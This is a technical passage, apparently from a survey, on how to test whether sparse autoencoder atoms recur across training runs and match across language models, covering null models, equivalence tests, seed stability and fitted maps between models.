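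A shuffle is valid only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order would carry no information if the networks were unrelated. Patil and colleagues looked for physical quantities among 512 atoms of networks that solve physics equations. For each quantity, they compared the best correlation on 4,000 held-out points in space and time with the best correlation after each of 500 shuffles. The real values were more than ten standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

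Neighbouring points have similar values, and shuffling destroys this smoothness, so it can understate the correlation expected by chance. That chance level would be about 0.06 for 4,000 independent points, but about 0.59 if the smoothness left only the equivalent of 40. The best correlation, 0.951, is well above both, but weaker ones may not be. Moving the whole field by a random distance, instead of shuffling single points, would preserve most of the smoothness. For text, we can use one activation per document or shuffle whole documents.

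#### Networks without training

Shuffling removes every connection between the inputs, including trivial ones, so if both models have an atom that responds to long texts, the match will score higher than every shuffled comparison. To test whether a match reflects something the models learned, we can run the comparison on untrained copies with random weights. An SAE can still find atoms for frequent words, for instance, in these copies, because they receive the same texts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic explanations can score well even on random structure. If untrained networks match as well as trained ones, the match comes from the texts and the method.

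Another way to judge an overlap is to compare it with what a different method finds in the same activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on five collections of text and found that any two shared 26–59% of their atoms. For principal component analysis, the share was mostly 0% and never above 15%, so not every method would find as much overlap in these activations. This is a fairly weak baseline, though, because principal components depend strongly on which texts are in the collection.

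### What a perfect match would score

Two models with the same concepts won't score 1, because each training run adds its own errors. To estimate the highest score two such models could reach, we can split the training data of one model in two, train an SAE with a different seed on each half, and compare the two SAEs in the usual way.

If runs on one model are more reliable than runs on the other, we can use the geometric mean of the two models' ceilings. Suppose the atoms learned from the first model have a cosine of 0.9 with the true atoms, and those from the second have a cosine of 0.8. If all errors are unrelated, two runs on the first model agree at 0.9² = 0.81, two runs on the second at 0.8² = 0.64, and one run on each at 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72. The geometric mean of the ceilings is also √(0.81 · 0.64) = 0.72, so dividing the score between the models by it gives 1, as it should when the concepts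 are the same. This fails if runs on one model repeat the same error, which makes the ceiling too high and the models look more different than they are.

The procedure itself is also worth testing. If we copy a dictionary, shuffle and rescale its atoms, and apply a known linear map to the activations and decoder vectors, the comparison should recover the original pairing with a score of 1.

### Equivalence needs a stated tolerance

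Beating a null model shows that two sets are more alike than expected by chance, but not that they are the same. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that they are the same either. Suppose agreement averages 0.80 between runs on the same model and 0.74 between runs on different models, and the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.04 to 0.16. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes 0.15, which would be a substantial loss. With fewer runs, the interval would be wider and a significant difference less likely, so if we took the lack of one as proof of equivalence, we would reach that conclusion most often from the experiments with the least data.

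Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. Before looking at the results, we state the largest difference we would consider unimportant, for example 0.05. We then claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.05 and 0.05. We use 90% rather than 95% because we run two one-sided tests, one for each limit, each with a 5% error rate. In the example, the interval extends from −0.02 to 0.14, so we can't claim equivalence. If the difference were 0.01 with a standard error of 0.015, the interval would extend from −0.015 to 0.035, and we could claim equivalence.

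The tolerance should depend on the purpose. If we want to reuse explanations from one dictionary for another, we could measure how quickly they become inaccurate as the similarity of the matched atoms falls. We must estimate the standard error from independent training runs. Five runs give ten pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each run appears in four of them. The thousands of atoms in one dictionary aren't independent either, since they all come from one run.

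### The whole procedure on one example

Suppose we want to know whether two language models, A and B, have the same concepts in a 768-dimensional layer. We have trained five SAEs on each model, all with 16,384 atoms and ReLU codes. We trained each one with a different seed and on a separate portion of the training data. We also have 100,000 texts that the SAEs were not trained on, with one activation per text from each model.

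1. State the claim. The codes can't be negative, so we allow permutation and positive scaling. We call the two sets equivalent if the score is at least 90% of the ceiling.
2. Use half of the texts for fitting and keep the other half for scoring.
3. Fit a linear map from A's activations to B's on the first half, and check its R² on the second. For unrelated models, R² on the first half would be 768/50,000, or about 0.015.
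4. Apply the map to A's decoder vectors and pair them with B's by Hungarian matching, using signed cosines.
5. On the second half, compute the correlation between the code values of each pair. Leave out atoms that are active on fewer than 20 texts, and report their number.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each null model, and for pairs of runs on the same model.
7. Resample the training runs to get a 90% interval for the score divided by the ceiling.

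The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Comparison | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| A with B | 0.52 |
| A with B, texts shuffled, 95th percentile | 0.00 |
| Random atoms with the covariance of the activations | 0.12 |
| SAEs on untrained copies of A and B | 0.21 |
| Two runs on A | 0.66 |
| Two runs on B | 0.60 |

The score of 0.52 is well above the scores of all the null models. It is more than twice the score for untrained networks, so the texts and the method alone don't explain the match. The ceiling is √(0.66 · 0.60) = 0.63, and 0.52 is 83% of it. This ceiling is slightly too high because two runs on the same model read identical activations, with no error from a fitted map.

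Suppose the 90% interval for this share runs from 79% to 87%. It lies entirely below 90%, so the two sets are not equivalent within our tolerance. An interval from 91% to 97% would have supported equivalence, and one from 84% to 95% would have been inconclusive.

Finally, we look at the individual pairs, because a mean of 0.52 could also come from half the atoms matching almost exactly and the other half hardly at all.

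## Do repeated training runs on one model find the same concepts?

Two SAEs on the same layer of one network take the same activations as input, so we can compare their atoms without fitting a linear map. If only the seed differs, any disagreement beyond the order of the atoms comes from the starting weights. Published results range from 30% of atoms in common to an average cosine of 0.87 between matched atoms, partly because the studies use different measures of agreement and different dictionary sizes.

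### Shared atoms across two and nine runs

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of the sixth layer's feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted an atom as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same atom in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their atoms. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 atoms, the figure was 30%.

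They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of a run's atoms had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every atom had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. So some atoms must recur in almost every run and others in almost none. The share of unmatched atoms fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero.

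Many of the unshared atoms were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each atom, then scored how well the explanation separated texts that activate the atom from texts that don't. Atoms found in more runs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of those unique to one run also scored well. One atom responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87, but its cosine with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, so it isn't typical, but it suggests that a single run can miss an interpretable concept.

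A good explanation is weak evidence that an atom reflects something the network learned, because explanations can also score well on networks with random weights. Recurrence across seeds is a better test. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. A large share of atoms recurred in almost every run on the trained network, but that share was much smaller on the random one.

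### Average similarity and firing frequency

Song and colleagues also used Pythia-160M, but with 16,384 atoms and the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Their TopK SAEs had an MCC of about 0.80 between runs. This is consistent with the 42%, because MCC is an average and can be that high even if many pairs match poorly. Paulo and Belrose's criterion also tests the encoder vectors, which lowers the count further.

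Two other differences would make Song and colleagues' figure higher. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows, and their dictionary was twice as large as Song and colleagues'. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings with the highest MCC. The amount of training would narrow the gap, since longer training raised agreement and Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens.

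The average also hides a strong dependence on how often an atom is active:

| Activations per million tokens | Atoms | Mean cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The lowest and highest rows contain only 1% of the atoms, so 0.74 to 0.89 describes this dictionary better than 0.51 to 0.96. Paulo and Belrose similarly found that the most frequently active atoms recurred in all nine of their runs and the rarest appeared in only one. Between these extremes, though, a significant number of unshared atoms were active more often than the average shared atom.

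### Whether ReLU or TopK is more stable

The two studies differ on which type of SAE gives more consistent results. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more shared atoms in ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty than in TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues compared seven types on Pythia-160M and found the highest MCC with TopK and its variant BatchTopK.

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues help to narrow down the reason. For each atom, they counted how many other runs contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They call an atom stable if this happens in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it happens in at most 5%. For dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on the seventh layer of GPT-2, they report:

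| SAE type | Active atoms per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

JumpReLU gives each atom its own threshold, below which its value is zero. ReLU is clearly the most stable type here, as Paulo and Belrose found. It also reconstructs the activations less well at a given sparsity, but that can't fully explain its stability. The second and third rows have almost the same explained variance, and ReLU is still more stable, though it needs nearly three times as many active atoms.

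The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. Both groups compare only decoder vectors, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same order of types at every threshold they tried, so an average should give a similar order. The two groups' dictionaries were also the same size. Song and colleagues used MCC to choose settings separately for each type, so this choice need not favour TopK, but it may have led to different levels of sparsity.

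A more likely reason is the treatment of rarely active atoms. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had many such atoms, which matched poorly and lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a term to the training loss that trains inactive atoms to reconstruct the remaining error. The base model and layer also differ, so the conflict isn't fully resolved. Training both types of SAE on both models with the same treatment of inactive atoms would test this explanation.

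Tests on artificial data disagree about whether TopK or ReLU SAEs do better. TopK did much better than ReLU in Song and colleagues' test with 16 atoms in eight dimensions. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 768 dimensions in *Beyond SAEs* and found that the result depends on the number of atoms. With 3,072 equally frequent atoms, both types recovered the true dictionary with a mean cosine of 0.98. With 9,216 atoms, ReLU still reached 0.78, but TopK fell to 0.23.

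### Dictionaries that are too large or too small

Song and colleagues' artificial data has 80 true atoms. SAEs with 160 atoms matched the true atoms better (0.95) than they matched each other (0.77), but only the second score includes the 80 surplus atoms. If the 80 atoms that match the true ones agree between runs at about 0.95² = 0.90, the surplus atoms must average about 0.64.

Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to selection ambiguity. An SAE with spare atoms can use several of them for one concept, and different runs may do this for different concepts. Suppose the true atoms are two perpendicular vectors, t₁ and t₂, and each SAE has four atoms. One run learns t₁ three times and t₂ once, while the other learns t₁ once and t₂ three times. Every learned atom is correct, and both runs have an MCC of 1 with the truth. But the best one-to-one pairing between the runs matches t₁ with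 t₁, t₂ with t₂, and the two remaining copies of t₁ with copies of t₂, so the MCC between runs is 0.5. A many-to-one comparison would find a perfect match for every atom, so a large gap between the two measures is a sign of duplicates.

If the dictionary is too small, the runs have to leave out some concepts, and they may leave out different ones. Song and colleagues tested this with 800 concepts in ten equal clusters and an SAE with 80 atoms. The clusters' frequencies were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The number of atoms the SAE used for each cluster was roughly proportional to the cluster's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most common cluster supplies 34% of the data but gets 38 of the 80 atoms, while the rarest supplies 3.4% and gets one or two. A real SAE may likewise have spare atoms for common concepts and far too few for rare ones, which would help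 explain why rare atoms agree less between runs.

Larger dictionaries can share more atoms in total even when they share a smaller percentage. In Paulo and Belrose's results, 42% of 32,768 atoms were shared, or about 13,800, compared with 30% of 131,072, or about 39,300. These figures come from different language models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A theory of which atoms recur

Peng and colleagues give a theory that predicts this growing common core. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a true dictionary, and that different sparse codes give clearly different activations. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K atoms on some inputs.

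They give an informal example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and could save a word by inventing one for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, that person would have to combine the new word with another meaning "no sidewalk". Using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" takes no more words in total, and each describes its object directly.

The theory also implies that an SAE with fewer atoms than the true dictionary should approximately recover the atoms most common in its training data, if it has the right sparsity and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. A larger SAE should recover those atoms and some rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes.

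Peng and colleagues also looked at hierarchies, such as places within regions. A broad concept can disappear when a larger dictionary splits it into narrower ones. The theory predicts that the broad concept should return once the dictionary is large enough for both levels, and they found cases where it did.

These experiments vary the dictionary size and the training data, not the seed alone. They support the idea of a common core but don't show how much of a dictionary should recur between seeds. The theory also assumes an SAE close to the best possible loss, while Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to a loss function with many local optima.

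### Changes that raise agreement

The penalty on large weights that Jedryszek and Crook tested on Pythia-70M raised the percentage of live atoms shared between runs but left most of the dictionary dead. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the dictionary's smaller effective size and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 atoms might learn similar features, but they did not train one for comparison.

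They also report that steering with an atom succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. The first figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled atoms because they had no valid explanation. Counting those atoms as failures lowers the success rate to 8.0%, so most of the improvement depends on excluding them.

The three changes that Nelson and colleagues made to the TopK SAE gave almost identical runs on artificial data. On activations from Pythia-160M, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, the results were mixed. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above:

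| SAE | Mean decoder cosine | Overlap of active atoms |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the dictionary penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in at least one. An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active atoms correspond, and 0.63 means about 31. Allowing negative values, the simplest of the three changes, gave the most consistent dictionaries and codes. On activations from the image model DINOv2, it again gave the highest decoder cosine, but the dictionary penalty gave the highest overlap. Codes can therefore become more consistent even when the dictionary becomes slightly less consistent.

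#### Solving for each code separately

Choi and colleagues go further and remove the encoder. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), finds a separate code for every activation z by minimising

½‖z − b − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with all fᵢ ≥ 0,

where dᵢ are the decoder vectors and b is the learned offset. An ordinary encoder has to produce the code in a single pass, with the same weights for every input. The errors it makes then affect the updates to the dictionary.

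The sparsity penalty makes the values too small. For example, if one atom of length one should have the value 3 and λ is 0.5, the minimum is at 2.5. ConSDL therefore keeps the active atoms and refits their values without the penalty, which restores the 3. It then updates the dictionary with the codes held fixed, and adds a penalty if two atoms active on the same input are too similar.

On artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where some atoms were much rarer than others. A further test suggests that the better codes have to be used during training. When Choi and colleagues kept a trained TopK dictionary with 3,072 atoms fixed and recomputed only the codes, the correlation with the true codes rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 9,216 atoms, where the dictionary was wrong, the correlation stayed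 at 0.05.

Averaged over 36 settings on two image models and two language models, ConSDL's mean decoder cosine between runs was 0.84 and the correlation between matched codes was 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six other SAE types, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best of the six on each measure. ConSDL therefore improves agreement between runs much more for the codes than for the dictionary, though none of the other six types did well on both measures.

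Consistency shouldn't be the only goal, because choosing settings by agreement alone can favor a more redundant dictionary. When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on similar atoms on Pythia-160M, the decoder cosine rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but the dictionary then contained 3,191 near-duplicates among its 12,288 atoms. ConSDL also takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and they haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

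#### More data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, the percentage of shared atoms rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9% for BatchTopK, and from 28.4% to 41.1% and then 47.3% for ReLU. At 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately long before its atoms settle.

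The two runs in each comparison may have had the same starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched atoms, and in two of them both atoms have the same index number (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). With unrelated starting weights, even one such coincidence would be very unlikely. If the runs started from the same weights, the percentages probably overstate how well runs with different seeds would agree.

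Training on much more data doesn't remove the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable atoms levelled off at about 8%. They also pooled the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the atoms that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable atoms, but the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

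### Different atoms in the same subspace

Two runs can also agree in a weaker sense, where individual atoms differ but groups of atoms span the same subspace. Suppose one run has the atoms (1, 0, 0) for redness and (0, 1, 0) for size, and the other has (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). No atom has a cosine above 0.71 with any atom in the other run, but both pairs span the same plane.

Principal angles measure this kind of agreement. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. We find the second in the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and continue until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. To compute the angles, we choose a basis of perpendicular unit vectors for each subspace and make them the columns of two matrices, Q and Q′. The singular values of QᵀQ′ are the cosines of the principal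 angles.

In the example, QᵀQ′ is a rotation matrix whose singular values are both 1, so both angles are zero. If the second run had (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.94, 0.34) instead, the singular values would be 1 and 0.94, and the angles would be 0 and 20 degrees. The angles don't depend on which atoms we use to span each subspace. Zero angles therefore mean the groups are the same up to an invertible linear map within the subspace, and that map may mix redness and size.

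Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable atoms agree in this weaker sense, using 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They measured how much variation the runs' directions capture, rather than principal angles. The r directions that best summarise one run's unstable atoms captured almost as much of the variation among another run's unstable atoms as that second run's own best r directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms from their decoder vectors in one run also worked about as well on the vectors of another. Both results would be unlikely if the unstable atoms pointed in unrelated directions each time.

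The agreement in the first result is more informative for small r than for large r, because larger random subspaces overlap more by chance. For two random p-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is p/d. This is 0.003 for two planes in 768 dimensions, so a close match would be unlikely by chance. But the unstable atoms' effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors substantially uses, was 59–65% of the full dimension, or about 450 to 500 directions. Random subspaces of that size have an average squared cosine of about 0.6. A comparison with random vectors that have the same covariance as the activations would show how much of the agreement comes from the directions in which the activations vary most.

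The stable atoms had a higher effective rank, about 80%. Part of this gap may be because there were over five times as many stable atoms as unstable ones, and a larger set of random vectors also has a higher effective rank.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how such instability can arise by generating 32-dimensional data from 100 known atoms, 80 in general directions and 20 in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 atoms in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the runs agreed better than chance on the subspace containing them.

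The free choice of atoms within the plane probably explains only part of this low rate. If another run has three evenly spaced atoms in the plane, about three quarters of the directions in it lie within 45 degrees of one of them and would count as matched. Some of the learned atoms probably also point partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable atom in a real model comes from a shared subspace.

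### Whether unstable atoms are still useful

Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the network uses. On this view, an atom can be useful even if no other run finds it. We can test its usefulness without training a second SAE, by checking whether it predicts a property of the text or whether steering with it changes the output.

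Some evidence also suggests that unstable atoms help with reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues continued to train dictionaries made of highly reproducible atoms, some atoms moved towards less reproducible directions. This would be unlikely if those directions were only noise.

Their other results suggest that a typical unstable atom matters little. Removing unstable atoms did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. This was true even though the unstable group was active about 1.6 times as often in total, since unstable atoms are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Explanations of unstable atoms also mentioned substrings more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable atoms), while stable atoms more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

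Song and colleagues accept that atoms from a single run are useful for exploration, but argue that stronger claims, such as those about causes or safety, need a measured level of stability. If the atoms change from run to run, researchers have to explain them again each time, and other groups can't easily check explanations of the network that rely on them.

Which side is right depends on the claim. "Steering with this atom makes the model write about law" is a claim about one vector, and we can test it directly. "The model represents law as a single unit" is a stronger claim, and it is hard to defend if other runs divide the same activations differently. For claims about a whole subspace, such as which information disappears when we remove it, it is enough for the subspace to recur across runs.

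Unstable atoms can matter even though their average effect is low. A concept active on one text in a million contributes almost nothing to average reconstruction, but it may be what safety auditors are looking for. In Song and colleagues' data, runs agreed least on the rarest atoms, so one SAE's lack of an atom for a rare concept is poor evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

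## Comparing concepts across different models

Unlike two SAEs on one network, two different networks share no coordinates. Each activation has 2,304 coordinates in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so we can't compute a cosine between vectors from the two. If the dimensions match, we can compute one, but we learn little from it. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, compared models that turn a whole text into one vector of 768 numbers. The average cosine between two models' vectors for the same text was between −0.03 and 0.04 for models built on different pretrained networks. It was between 0.38 and 0.68 for models built on the same one, BERT, presumably because they kept some of BERT's coordinates.

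To get around this problem, researchers correlate the values of atoms on shared inputs, fit a map between the two activation spaces, train one dictionary on both models, or align the spaces without shared inputs.

### Correlating values on shared inputs

The simplest method compares the atoms' values rather than their vectors. We run the same texts through both models, record every atom's value on every token, and pair each atom with the one in the other model whose values correlate best with its own. This tests the first equation of Definition 4, under which matching evaluations differ only by a shift and a scale, but with code values in place of evaluations. Both models must accept the same inputs, and we must be able to line up their values. If the models tokenize text differently, we have to compare one value per text for each atom instead, such as its highest.

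In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired atoms in this way for language models that use the same tokens, then tested whether the paired atoms' decoder vectors are also arranged alike. The paired vectors form two matrices with corresponding rows, so we can apply measures designed for whole layers, with atoms in place of inputs. SVCCA, one of the measures they used, keeps the main directions of each matrix and then applies CCA, so it ignores invertible linear maps between those directions. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of atoms in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Rotating one model's vectors leaves this score unchanged, but shearing them generally changes it.

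For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. This may mean that the two sets of vectors match fairly well up to a linear map, but that the distances between vectors within each set match much less well.

Lan and colleagues computed these scores after removing pairs that responded mainly to padding, spaces or punctuation, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several atoms shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, so the scores don't measure how well the other 80% match. The selection used activations, not decoder vectors, so comparing the decoder vectors isn't circular. But removing the padding and punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably.

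Lan and colleagues also compared groups of atoms that share a topic. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for 24 atoms about emotions and 0.59 for 228 atoms about time. Shuffling the pairs within each group lowered the scores to 0.15 and 0.05, so small groups also score higher by chance. Between two generations of Gemma, 21 atoms about countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

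Individual atoms can match across models even when the overall geometry differs. According to Lan and colleagues, a set of pairs can have an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Such atoms respond to similar tokens, but their vectors are arranged differently in each model. The rotated atoms in our comparison of similarity measures showed the reverse, with identical geometry but no exact matches between atoms.

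### Equal values with unequal effects

Even perfectly correlated atoms may affect their models' outputs differently. Suppose our texts describe fruit, and redness and ripeness always have the same value in them. Model A computes an output as twice its redness atom. Model B computes the same output as twice its ripeness atom, and also has a redness atom that no later layer uses. The two redness atoms correlate perfectly with each other and with both outputs. But if we raise each of them by 1, A's output rises by 2 and B's doesn't change.

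*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* applies Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to interpretability. The hierarchy's three levels are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different). Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. A correlation between atoms in two models is an association, so it doesn't show that the atoms have the same effect. Showing that requires changing both atoms and comparing the results.

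### Carrying vectors through a fitted map

The second method fits a map between activations and uses it to move concept vectors from one model to the other. Let h_A and h_B be the two models' activations on the same token. Linear regression gives a map in each direction:

h_B ≈ U h_A + u,

h_A ≈ D h_B + v.

To use an SAE from model A in model B, we map B's activation to A, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back. An encoder vector e then computes

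⟨e, D h_B + v⟩ = ⟨Dᵀe, h_B⟩ + ⟨e, v⟩,

and a decoder vector d with the value f contributes f · Ud to the result. So e becomes Dᵀe and d becomes Ud, while u and v affect only the offsets. This is the rule that Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, derive. If D is the inverse of U, then Dᵀ is U^(−T), the rule for reading vectors in the cat and happy example. Models of different widths need two separate maps because a matrix that isn't square has no inverse.

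It is easy to use U for both kinds of vector by mistake. In the cat and happy example, T turns cat's reading vector (1, −1) into (−1, −2). Reading the new activation (5, 6) with this vector gives −17 instead of 2.

Probes follow the rule for encoder vectors, and steering vectors follow the rule for decoder vectors without the constant u. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so u cancels.

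Fitting an unrestricted affine map between the two activation spaces tests whether they are equivalent up to such a map. Restricting the map to rotations and reflections tests whether they have the same geometry. Both tests require running the two models on the same inputs and holding some of those inputs out for testing. To find out whether the individual atoms agree, we also need to compare the transferred vectors with the atoms that the other model's own SAE has learned.

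The method also assumes that a linear map exists. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained on the same data build their representations from one universal set of basis features, and proposes that an affine map therefore connects any two models' representations. This doesn't follow if there are more features than dimensions. Suppose three features have the writing vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in one model and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) in the other, and that each occurs alone, at varying strengths. The first two features force the map to be the identity, which doesn't send (1, 1) to (1, −1). The models have the same three concepts, and correlating the features' values would show this, but no affine map fits. A poor fit is therefore weak evidence that two models have different concepts.

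### Experiments with fitted maps

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They then tested the maps by intervention, replacing one model's activations at a layer with activations mapped from the other and letting the remaining layers predict the next token. The table gives the average loss on web text, where lower is better.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
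|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When an affine map is used to feed GPT-2 small's activations into GPT-2 medium, the later layers of GPT-2 medium predict almost as well as GPT-2 small does by itself. The map preserves much less useful information for Gemma. Feeding the smaller Gemma model's activations into the larger one gives a loss 0.76 above the smaller model's own, which means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by more than half.

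Chen and colleagues also mapped the smaller model's activations to the larger model and back, which raised the loss by less than 1%. This is poor evidence that the models share concepts, because a wider space can hold a complete copy of a narrower one. A pair of maps that only copied the activations into the larger space and back would pass this test even if the models were unrelated.

SAEs transferred to the larger model reconstructed its activations less well than SAEs trained on it directly. One reason is that the transferred vectors can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. Transferred SAEs were still a useful starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, starting from one reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30–50%, even after including the computation used to fit the map.

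The researchers computed a steering vector for each of several European languages and moved it between the two Gemma models. On average, the transferred vectors made a model answer in the target language even though the prompts didn't ask for it. But the results fell into two groups, as the vectors for some languages worked about as well as the model's own and those for others hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Bello and colleagues also report that affine maps can preserve the effect of steering vectors moved from small models to large ones.

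To find out which atoms transfer, Chen and colleagues multiplied each atom's value by its direct contribution to the next token's score, then correlated these products between the original and transferred atoms. This is closer to comparing the atoms' effects than correlating their values alone, though they acknowledge that it is still only a correlation. In GPT-2, atoms that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to content tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

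#### Maps between model families

Models in the same family share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so agreement between families is stronger evidence than agreement within one. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) mapped an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 labelled atoms, to GPT-2 and to models from the Qwen, Ministral and Llama families. To avoid having to match different tokens, they took the highest value of every atom and every neuron in each text. They fitted the maps on 500,000 texts and tested them on another 500,000.

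One test ranked the held-out texts by their similarity to an atom's transferred vector and checked whether the texts that activate the atom in Gemma came first. A perfect ranking has an average precision of 1, and a random one had 0.046. With orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections, average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49 for the reported models and layers. The transferred vectors carry information about the atoms, but they are far from exact copies.

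In another test, Puri and colleagues took a neuron in Llama, generated texts about its concept, averaged the values of the Gemma atoms on those texts, mapped the average to Llama and noted how highly the original neuron ranked. The average of 1/rank was 0.97 with orthogonal Procrustes and 0.03 with linear regression. The random baseline was 0.015, which is what we would expect with 454 candidates, the number of neurons with validated descriptions. So the method seems to have picked the right neuron out of those 454, which is easier than finding it in the whole layer.

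Regression's failure doesn't show that the models differ by a rotation rather than a general linear map. A regression weight measures what one atom adds when all the others stay fixed, so with thousands of correlated atoms it can be a bad guide to which neuron responds to a concept. Lack of data doesn't explain the failure, because regression did well with 10,000 texts and worse with more. The ranking test also favours rotations, because it uses the same vector to write a concept and to read it, and a general linear map, unlike a rotation, transforms writing and reading vectors differently.

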